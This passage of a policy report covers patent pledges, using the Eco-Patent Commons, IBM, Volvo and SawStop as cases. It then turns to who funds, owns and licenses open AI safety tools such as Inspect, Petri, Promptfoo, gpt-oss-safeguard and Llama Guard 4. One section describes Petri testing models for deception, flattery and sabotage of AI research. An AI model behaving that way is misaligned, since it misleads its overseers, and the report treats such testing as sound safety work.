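To see whether anyone used the pledged inventions, the researchers counted citations. A patent application cites earlier patents on related inventions, so an invention that others build on should collect more citations. They matched 90 of the pledged inventions with 94 similar unpledged ones by year, type of technology and patent office, and followed both groups until 2016. If the pledge worked, citations to the pledged inventions should have risen relative to the others afterwards.

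The study found no increase in citations to the pledged inventions after the pledge. In its preferred model, later patents cited them about 25% less often than the matched inventions, and this gap was about the same before and after the pledge. The estimated change was about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a small increase but probably not a large one. Simpler models suggested that citations to the pledged inventions fell further behind after the pledge.

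The companies did not seem to value the patents much. Contreras and colleagues traced 236 of the patents in July 2017 and found only 27 still in force or awaiting a decision. Owners had stopped paying the fees on 90, and another 61 had reached the end of their terms. When Xerox pledged a method for extracting pollutants from soil, four of its five patents on the method had expired, and the fifth expired less than a year and a half later.

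The researchers also wrote to inventors whose own patents cited a pledged one. Only ten answered, and none knew that the patent they had cited was free to use. All ten worked for companies that had joined the scheme. So small a survey proves little about outsiders, but if member companies had not told their own engineers about the scheme, outsiders were unlikely to have heard of it.

Citations record only the uses that lead to another patent, so they would miss a factory that adopted one of the wastewater methods without inventing anything new. The Eco-Patent Commons kept no record of who used its patents, so nobody can fill that gap now.

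### What went wrong inside the organisation

Contreras and colleagues interviewed representatives of seven member companies and of the two organisations that had hosted the scheme. Every respondent mentioned that the scheme kept no record of use. The members had chosen not to ask users to register because they thought it would put people off. As a result, staff could not show their managers that the scheme was achieving anything, and the companies had no success stories to publicise.

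The website made the patents hard to use. It sorted them by owner, so someone looking for a way to clean water had to open them one by one. It usually gave the patent number for only one country, leaving users to find out whether patents existed elsewhere, and some of the numbers were wrong. It also offered no technical help, though an engineer who wants to build a treatment plant usually needs advice, drawings and training as well as the patent.

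Several interviewees believed the scheme was meant for developing countries. But the researchers found only twelve of the pledged patents in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, and none in any low-income country, so companies in most poorer countries were already free to use the inventions.

The members did not coordinate their pledges and contributed mostly unrelated inventions, so a company building a complete system might still have needed patents that remained closed. The scheme had no staff of its own, and its two hosts received no extra money for running it. They apparently took it on as a favour to IBM, an important member of both. Recruitment was slow, partly because finding suitable patents took work and partly because company lawyers disliked giving away anything that might be valuable.

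### Why the results differed

IBM led both schemes, and both let people use the patents free of charge, so the difference must lie elsewhere.

| | IBM's software pledge | Eco-Patent Commons |
|---|---|---|
| What the owners pledged | 500 patents from one company, concentrated in a few kinds of software | 94 mostly unrelated inventions from 13 companies |
| Value of the patents | Cited about as often as comparable patents | Cited about 25% less than comparable patents |
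| Whether users knew | IBM announced it during a well-known lawsuit | None of ten inventors surveyed knew |
| What else users needed | Programming skills, which they already had | Equipment, training and sometimes other patents |
| What researchers measured | Launches of new products | Citations in later patents |

The last row limits the comparison, because a study of citations to IBM's software patents might also have found no effect. Otherwise, the two schemes differed mainly in whether patents had been stopping anyone. SCO's lawsuit and the warnings about Linux had frightened people who wanted to write open-source software, and IBM's pledge removed part of that danger. Few people seem to have wanted the environmental inventions even before the pledge, so opening those patents removed an obstacle for hardly anyone.

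Low patent value may partly explain the lack of demand, but the evidence is mixed. IBM's pledged patents were cited as often as comparable ones, though they contained slightly fewer claims and so might be easier to challenge in court. An earlier study, summarised by Contreras and colleagues, found that the environmental patents were worth less than others of their type but about as much as the rest of their owners' portfolios. The companies had given away typical patents from fields outside their main business, rather than picking out their worst.

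A pledge that covers an AI safety tool should usually resemble IBM's. Developers build such tools on one another's work (a monitor for AI agents might reuse someone else's classifier and logging code, for example), and start-ups gained most from IBM's pledge in markets where this happens. Programmers can also get much of the know-how from working code, which ARIA requires its tooling teams to publish alongside the patent pledge. A pledge on a method without the code, the test data or the record of past attacks would be more like the Eco-Patent Commons.

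IBM's patent pledge was valuable because people feared lawsuits, and people working in AI safety may not have that fear. If nobody is holding back because of patents, a pledge will not bring in new users, though it may still be worth making as protection against a later lawsuit.

The risk of repeating the environmental scheme is greatest if a government or industry body asks AI companies to contribute "safety patents" to a common collection. A company could contribute only patents its lawyers considered harmless to give up. The organiser would do better to ask developers which patents worry them and then approach the owners of those patents. It could also track use without requiring registration, since software projects can count downloads and see which other public projects depend on their code.

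### Volvo's seat belt

Advocates of open patents often cite the three-point seat belt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959. Volvo is widely credited with letting other carmakers use the patent without payment, though popular accounts seldom say on what terms. The patent covered one arrangement of the straps and buckle. Other belts, including some that crossed the chest, already existed, so carmakers could fit belts without Volvo's patent, and free access to it gave them a better design.

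In the United States, federal regulators required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984. Bohlin's US patent dated from 1962 and would have expired in 1979 whatever Volvo did, because US patents then lasted 17 years. The free patent may have made it easier for regulators to require a good belt and for carmakers to accept the rule, but it cannot explain why people started wearing one.

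Drivers had to put on a seat belt for every journey, and many AI safety tools also depend on continued cooperation. A developer can install a free monitor and then switch it off because it slows the product down. A test that runs automatically before every release is less likely to be switched off this way, at least while the company requires it.

### The table-saw brake

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat table. In 2017, about 26,500 Americans went to an emergency department after touching one, and about 2,800 of them lost a finger or other body part, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC) proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). In 2004, SawStop, a small American company, began selling a saw that puts a small electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and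 a brake stops the blade, whose momentum carries it below the table. SawStop's data covered more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury.

SawStop's founders took out many patents on the technology. In April 2003, before the product was on sale, they also petitioned the regulator to require this kind of protection on every table saw. The rule would have reduced injuries and also forced SawStop's competitors to license its patents or invent a way around them.

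Bosch, a much larger toolmaker, invented its own version, called REAXX, which used an explosive charge to pull the blade down. In July 2015 SawStop asked the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, to block the Bosch saws. The commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and banned imports of the saws in January 2017. The two products had performed about equally well in the safety regulator's tests. When a probe standing in for a finger touched the blade, SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into it and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

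This case is much clearer evidence than either study that patents can block a safety device, because a patent owner forced a finished, effective product off the market. A non-aggression pledge would have prevented the ban only if it covered machines. A pledge limited to "software inventions", like the one Protocol Labs wrote, would probably not have covered a saw.

Even so, the patents may not have been the only thing keeping Bosch's saw off the US market. Feldman (2023), a member of the safety commission, notes in his *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* that Bosch and SawStop settled in August 2018, but Bosch later said it had no plans to bring the saw back. The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bosch lacked permission or had lost interest. The patents also had not stopped the Felder Group from selling a system that senses an approaching hand and pulls the blade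 down with magnets, though only as an option on its most expensive sliding saw.

### A rule that depended on one company's patents

CPSC proposed a rule in May 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. The rule required saws to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe met the blade at one metre per second, but it did not require SawStop's method. CPSC expected it to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It also expected the price of the cheapest saws to rise from as little as $129 to $400 or more.

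The patents became one of the main arguments against the rule. The regulator's economists thought that most manufacturers would have to license the technology, which could give its owners great power over the price. SawStop's founder, Stephen Gass, held more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016. TTS, the German company that bought SawStop in 2017, said in 2019 that it would not work out a licence until doing so no longer looked like "a futile exercise". Feldman later asked both companies whether they would license on fair terms. The Power Tool Institute, a manufacturers' group that opposed the rule, said in a fact sheet quoted in Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* that nobody could be sure SawStop would license on reasonable terms.

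SawStop replied in early 2024 by offering to dedicate one patent, known as the '840 patent, to the public, but only on the day that a rule requiring the technology on all table saws took effect. SawStop thought this was probably many years away. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had called this patent their key obstacle, and that "we will not allow this patent to be an obstacle to a safer future", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024).

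SawStop's condition was not met, so its offer gave competitors nothing. In August 2025 the regulator, with Feldman now its acting chairman, announced that it would drop the proposal along with several others. In a statement from CPSC, he said the agency would not spend its resources on rules that reduced consumer choice or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage over American companies. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the Federal Trade Commission had also recommended rolling back the proposal, over the objections of the National Consumers League. The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025).

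An unconditional offer might not have saved the rule either, because manufacturers would still have had to redesign their products. *CPSC Seeks Comments on Its Proposed Safety Standard Addressing Blade Contact Injuries* (2023), a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, gives an estimated redesign cost of $100,000 to $700,000 per model. If a company sold 10,000 saws of one model, that would add $10 to $70 to the cost of each, not counting the brake. Many woodworkers also told the regulator that they wanted to choose for themselves between a cheap saw and a safe one.

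### What the saw case means for AI tools

Software avoids some of these costs. A company that adopts an open monitor for AI agents does not have to retool a factory, and each extra copy of the code costs almost nothing. But a patent pledge does not lower the cost of installing and running the monitor. If that cost is high, companies could raise the same objections about price and choice as the saw manufacturers, even if every relevant patent were free to use.

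The regulator's experience with blade guards also shows the risk of relying on safety devices that users can remove. From 2010 the industry's voluntary standard required new saws to have an improved guard that was easier to remove and refit. Injuries stayed at about 30,000 a year until 2021. In a Power Tool Institute analysis of 299 accidents, about a third involved saws with the new guard, and more than half of those users had removed it before they were hurt. A brake inside the machine still protects users who have removed the guard. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safeguard that the company serving the model runs on its own computers, where customers cannot disable it.

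The timing of a patent's release matters most to anyone who hopes a government will one day require a safety method. SawStop sought a rule first and offered a patent 21 years later, after two of its patents had expired and opponents had used the rest as an argument against the rule. Suppose an AI company patents a way to stop a dangerous agent and promises to open the patent once the law requires every developer to use such a method. Officials drafting the law would have to trust that promise when estimating the cost of compliance, and rivals would have a reason to oppose the law. If the company opened the patent at once, other developers could try the method, and officials could see what it cost them to run.

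Patents may also have helped to create the brake. SawStop was a small company selling an unfamiliar product against large competitors, and without patents Bosch could have copied the idea and undersold SawStop. That argument is much weaker for a safety tool that a public funder has already paid for.

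## Adoption, upkeep and ownership of open AI safety tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its testing framework, Inspect, with public money and released it for free in May 2024. Inspect runs multi-step tests on AI models, scores the results and keeps detailed logs. Other laboratories and governments now rely on it. The table compares Inspect with a tool that its developer handed to a non-profit, a tool that its makers sold to OpenAI, and two safety classifiers released on very different terms.

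| Tool | Licence | Who develops it now | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | AISI; its creator is now at the non-profit Meridian Labs | Apollo Research, METR, several government bodies |
| Petri | Open source | Meridian Labs, previously Anthropic | Anthropic, AISI |
| Promptfoo | MIT | OpenAI, previously an independent start-up | 350,000 developers, by its founders' count |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI | Discord, SafetyKit and others, in early tests |
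| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's own | Meta | NVIDIA offers it to its customers |

### Why an evaluator gave up its own framework

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models, had already written its own framework and run tens of thousands of test samples on it when it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains the decision. The lab had worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features, and spending weeks converting its old tests. But it expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes in which an AI agent can act without touching real systems. It had also found it painful to convert its tests whenever a partner used a different framework.

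Inspect's developers impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within hours and sometimes adding a feature by the next morning. Apollo expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years. The MIT licence made the switch possible, but Apollo's decision also depended heavily on the developers, whom the licence does not oblige to provide support or maintenance.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, contributes code to Inspect and has built a cloud platform on top of it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. More than 50 people had contributed code to Inspect by late 2024, including staff of AI companies and other governments' safety institutes, and the number has since passed 240. The accounts from Apollo and METR are better evidence of use than the number of contributors, because both organisations rebuilt their work around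 the tool.

It is not entirely clear who is in charge of Inspect. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a listing for the software, names the institute as author, and the code is in a UK government account. But JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is now a founder at Meridian Labs, and Anthropic lists Inspect among Meridian's tools. The MIT licence makes this matter less, because Meridian could continue from the last public version without permission if AISI lost its budget.

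### The bill for Inspect Evals

Inspect Evals, Inspect's companion project, is a collection of ready-made tests. Its maintainers counted more than 70 in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), eight months after the launch, and AISI now counts more than 200. Its users have included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. CAISI based its own version of a hacking test on the public copy.

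Tests need upkeep even when nobody edits them, because the software they depend on changes. Some tests stopped working when Hugging Face released a new version of its software. A test can also keep running but behave differently without anyone noticing, which is worse for someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Users who did not trust the code ran their own checks, so several organisations did the same work.

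In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, the non-profit that ran the project, appealed for $50,000 in *Inspect Evals*. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but AISI's budget was tight and the new contract had to include VAT, so the money covered only 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 over three months. Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions within a few days. The $50,000 would bring the budget to about £90,000 and pay for all three staff.

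Individuals covered the shortfall. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a fund he could allocate and said a large funder ought to provide hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. The sum was tiny compared with the budgets of the organisations that used the tests, but each had a reason to wait for another to pay, since a bug fixed for one would be fixed for all.

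Donated code does not solve this, because someone has to review it. Arcadia reported that its workload grew as more people contributed. By November 2026, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the London non-profit Generality Labs maintained the collection and accepted code only from people it had approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload the logs that demonstrate it. People who write new tests can list them in a register that links to code they host themselves, which presumably leaves the upkeep with them.

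ARIA could face the same difficulty with its proof-checking tools, since it cancelled the organisation that was going to maintain them.

### Keeping improvements private

A company that improves an MIT-licensed tool can keep the improvement private, but it may then have to adapt it to each new version it adopts. This is more work when a framework changes quickly, and AISI published ten versions of Inspect in August 2026 alone. If the company contributes the change and the maintainers accept it, they will usually keep it working. Apollo planned to contribute features and tutorials, and METR contributes code, so the largest users do have some reason to contribute.

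The incentive to share improvements is much weaker for a classifier. If a bank retrains an open safety model on its own fraud records, the improved model keeps working without any new release from the original developer, and the bank gains nothing by publishing it. The bank may also have good reasons not to publish it, such as its customers' privacy. A funder that wants such improvements shared would have to pay for them or require sharing by contract.

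### Petri moves to a non-profit

Anthropic released Petri, an open tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. One AI model, the "auditor", puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a second, the "judge", scores the transcripts for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests and similar behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and lists it among the extensions to Inspect, another open tool.

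In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. The company said it wanted to keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral and credible. Anthropic had earlier given the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation for similar reasons.

If OpenAI's model scored badly on Petri while Anthropic controlled it, OpenAI could blame the test. OpenAI could check the published code for bias, but Anthropic would still decide which behaviours to test and when to change the scoring. Moving those decisions to Meridian deals with that problem. The move does not by itself pay Meridian's engineers, though Anthropic has a practical interest in helping as long as it relies on Petri to test its own models.

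### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they say that 130,000 developers used it every month and that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The company had 23 staff.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo and build the technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses. OpenAI did not disclose the price. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites a valuation of $119 million after a $22 million funding round the year before. According to the project's page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and remains open source under the MIT licence.

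Anyone who downloaded Promptfoo before the sale kept all their rights to that version. They can run it indefinitely, change it, sell products containing it and publish a "fork", a separate continuation of the project, all without OpenAI's permission. Promptfoo runs its tests on the user's own machine, so OpenAI cannot stop the tests by shutting down a server.

The licence gives users no right to anything the developers have yet to write. OpenAI could publish next year's version under a closed licence and include code that outside volunteers contributed under MIT, which allows this. Users also have no claim on the 23 staff, any service the company hosts, or the tool's name. Anyone who forked the tool would probably have to rename it and persuade users to switch.

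OpenAI and the founders have promised more than the licence requires. Both say they will continue the open-source project, and the founders add that it will keep supporting models from many companies. These are statements of intent that don't specify a duration or a minimum level of staffing. Judging by the Moderna case, users could probably do little if OpenAI changed its mind. TechInformed describes OpenAI's public commitments as limited, though important for current users.

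A fork run by eight people, about a third of Promptfoo's old staff, would cost nearly £1 million a year. This assumes about £120,000 per person per year, based on Arcadia's £90,000 for three people over three months. If 100 of the large companies that use the tool shared the bill, each would pay less than £10,000, a trivial sum for any of them, but each would prefer to let the others pay. They would probably organise a fork only if OpenAI did something that seriously harmed them, such as dropping support for competitors' models.

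OpenAI now controls Promptfoo, a tool that developers use to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and others. Promptfoo's page lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has biased the comparisons, and because the code is public, a competitor could find a crude attempt to do so. Bias would be harder to notice if Promptfoo added new attacks on the weaknesses of other companies' models before adding attacks on those of OpenAI's.

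Customers of a closed product have far less protection when the company behind it is sold. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* recounts Twitter's 2018 purchase of Smyte, a start-up that sold tools against abuse and fraud. Twitter cut off Smyte's other customers almost immediately. They had only rented access to a service, so they had no code to fall back on.

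### Two classifiers on different terms

OpenAI and Meta both let people download safety classifiers free of charge, but on very different terms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models of different sizes, released under Apache 2.0. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A gaming forum, for example, could write its own rule about discussing cheats and later change it without retraining the model.

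Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy, self-harm and election misinformation. Under the terms in Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, people must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation to get the model, and anyone who builds it into a product must display the words "Built with Llama". The licence excludes any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, unless Meta agrees otherwise. Only a few companies are that large, but they include some of Meta's main rivals, and sharing a safeguard was supposed to let rivals adopt it too.

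Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) adds further limits, two of which could directly affect safety work. First, it withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 reads images, so on a literal reading a Berlin start-up may not build with it, though it may use a finished product that contains it. Second, the policy prohibits dangerous uses of Llama 4, including the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta presumably meant to stop the model from controlling facilities such as power stations, but an electricity company that wanted to use Llama Guard 4 to screen instructions to its AI agents would need legal advice on whether the ban also covers that.

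Meta can end the Llama 4 licence if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. A user who sues anyone on the ground that Llama 4 infringes their intellectual property loses the whole licence, whereas under Apache 2.0 they would lose only the patent licence. ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, says the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", which is a fair description of Apache 2.0 for versions already published.

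The classifier with the best licence terms is not the best one for every purpose. OpenAI admits that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. Safety Reasoner, a similar system OpenAI uses internally, has taken up to 16% of the total computing power for some recent launches. OpenAI reduces this load by having small, fast classifiers pick out the content that needs a closer look. A firm with one graphics processor might sensibly accept Meta's conditions and choose Llama Guard 4, which fits on that processor.

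There is little evidence that people use either classifier in live products. SafetyKit, Tomoro, Discord and ROOST tested OpenAI's model before its release, and Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) reports that engineers from several companies tried it at an event on child safety. These trials do not show that anyone kept using it. NVIDIA's listing for Llama Guard 4 shows only that customers can get the model. OpenAI has continued to add to its tool, publishing ready-written policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026 (OpenAI, *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

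### Missing and misleading licence labels

Users can rely on a licence only if they know which one applies. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets used to train language models. On popular hosting sites, labels omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases, and error rates exceeded 50%. The audit did not cover safety tools, but safety classifiers learn from such data. If a team trains a filter on data that a hosting site has wrongly marked as free for commercial use, releasing the filter under an Apache licence does not give companies the data owner's permission.

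Licensing information for the tools described here has smaller gaps. The MIT licence is listed on the package page for Inspect, but no licence is listed for Inspect Evals, so users have to look in the code. In its announcement of Petri, Anthropic calls the tool open source without saying which licence it carries. ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard open source, while OpenAI calls it "open-weight". François and colleagues prefer the broader word "open" for systems with some parts kept private.

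A label can also overstate a licence's protection. The download page for OpenAI's larger model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says Apache 2.0 lets developers build without "patent risk", but the licence's patent grant does not protect them against patents held by outsiders, such as Columbia or Preamble.

Funders could prevent most of these problems cheaply by requiring a licence file in every repository, the same licence name on every site that offers the tool, and a list of the training data with its terms. A program can check the first two, but a person has to read the data's terms.

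### Who pays for upkeep

Public money kept Inspect going, but short government contracts make it hard to keep staff. Arcadia had to raise money for a three-month period that had already begun. Venture capital paid for much faster growth at Promptfoo. But investors need to get their money back, usually through a sale, so a tool funded this way is likely to get a new owner.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) takes a third approach, relying on donations from large companies. It launched in February 2025 with about $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer. *Launching ROOST* (François) gives the figure as $28 million. At Arcadia's costs, that would pay about 33 engineers for five years. The sum is substantial for shared tools, but it will run out, and the tools are meant to make several donors' own products safer.

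ROOST offers to help companies choose a licence, package their code so that others can run it, and maintain it afterwards (ROOST, 2025). A company that wants to release an internal tool often has nobody to do that work. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey, its software for detecting abuse as it happens.

ROOST has also made a closed tool open by buying it. It used philanthropic money and free legal help to buy the technology of Cove, a start-up, and turned it into Coop, a program moderators use to review harmful content. Lauren Wagner, who had invested in Cove and so had an interest in praising the deal, called it a new model for safety infrastructure. Other funders could copy it. They could try a finished product before buying it, which is impossible when a grant pays for something not yet built. The seller is also paid for the risk it took,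 which partly answers the objection that free release discourages private companies from building safety tools.

Coop still needs upkeep after the purchase. ROOST offers the code, a deployment guide, public meetings every two weeks and a chat server where users help each other.

### Paying for a closed tool instead

A company may reasonably choose a paid safety tool over an open one. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of a 2024 meeting of more than 45 experts, lists high deployment costs and a lack of expertise among the barriers to open safety tools. There is no standard way to report how well classifiers work, so developers struggle to compare them and have to run slow evaluations of their own.

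Suppose a small firm wants a monitor for its AI agent. A free monitor takes a quarter of an engineer's time to install, update and repair, which costs £30,000 a year at Arcadia's rate. A vendor that charges £20,000 and does this work itself is cheaper. If the firm later runs ten agents on the same installation, the free monitor may cost little more, while the vendor may well charge for each agent. The free tool tends to suit large users with their own engineers, and researchers who need to see how it works.

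The vendor's contract can also guarantee things that free software doesn't, such as a reply within an hour or compensation if the monitor fails. Inspect's developers answered Apollo quickly by choice, and Arcadia's target for replying to a bug report was three days. The MIT and Apache licences disclaim liability. Meta's terms for Llama Guard 4 go further and require users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the model leads to a third-party claim.

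Liability clauses are often worth less than customers hope, since vendors usually cap them at about what the customer has paid. If a monitor that costs £20,000 a year misses an attack that does £5 million of damage, a cap of one year's fees would limit compensation to 0.4% of the loss. The guaranteed response time may be worth more to the customer. There is also a risk that another company buys the vendor and ends the service, as happened to Smyte's customers.

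A firm can avoid much of the work of running an open tool by paying a supplier to do it. The firm gets a contract and a person to call, and if the supplier raises its price or closes, another can take over the same code. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both allow this kind of business. However, suppliers have to find enough customers, and a supplier that fixes a bug in the public code also fixes it for its competitors. A funder could help by paying for the shared fixes and leaving suppliers to compete on service.
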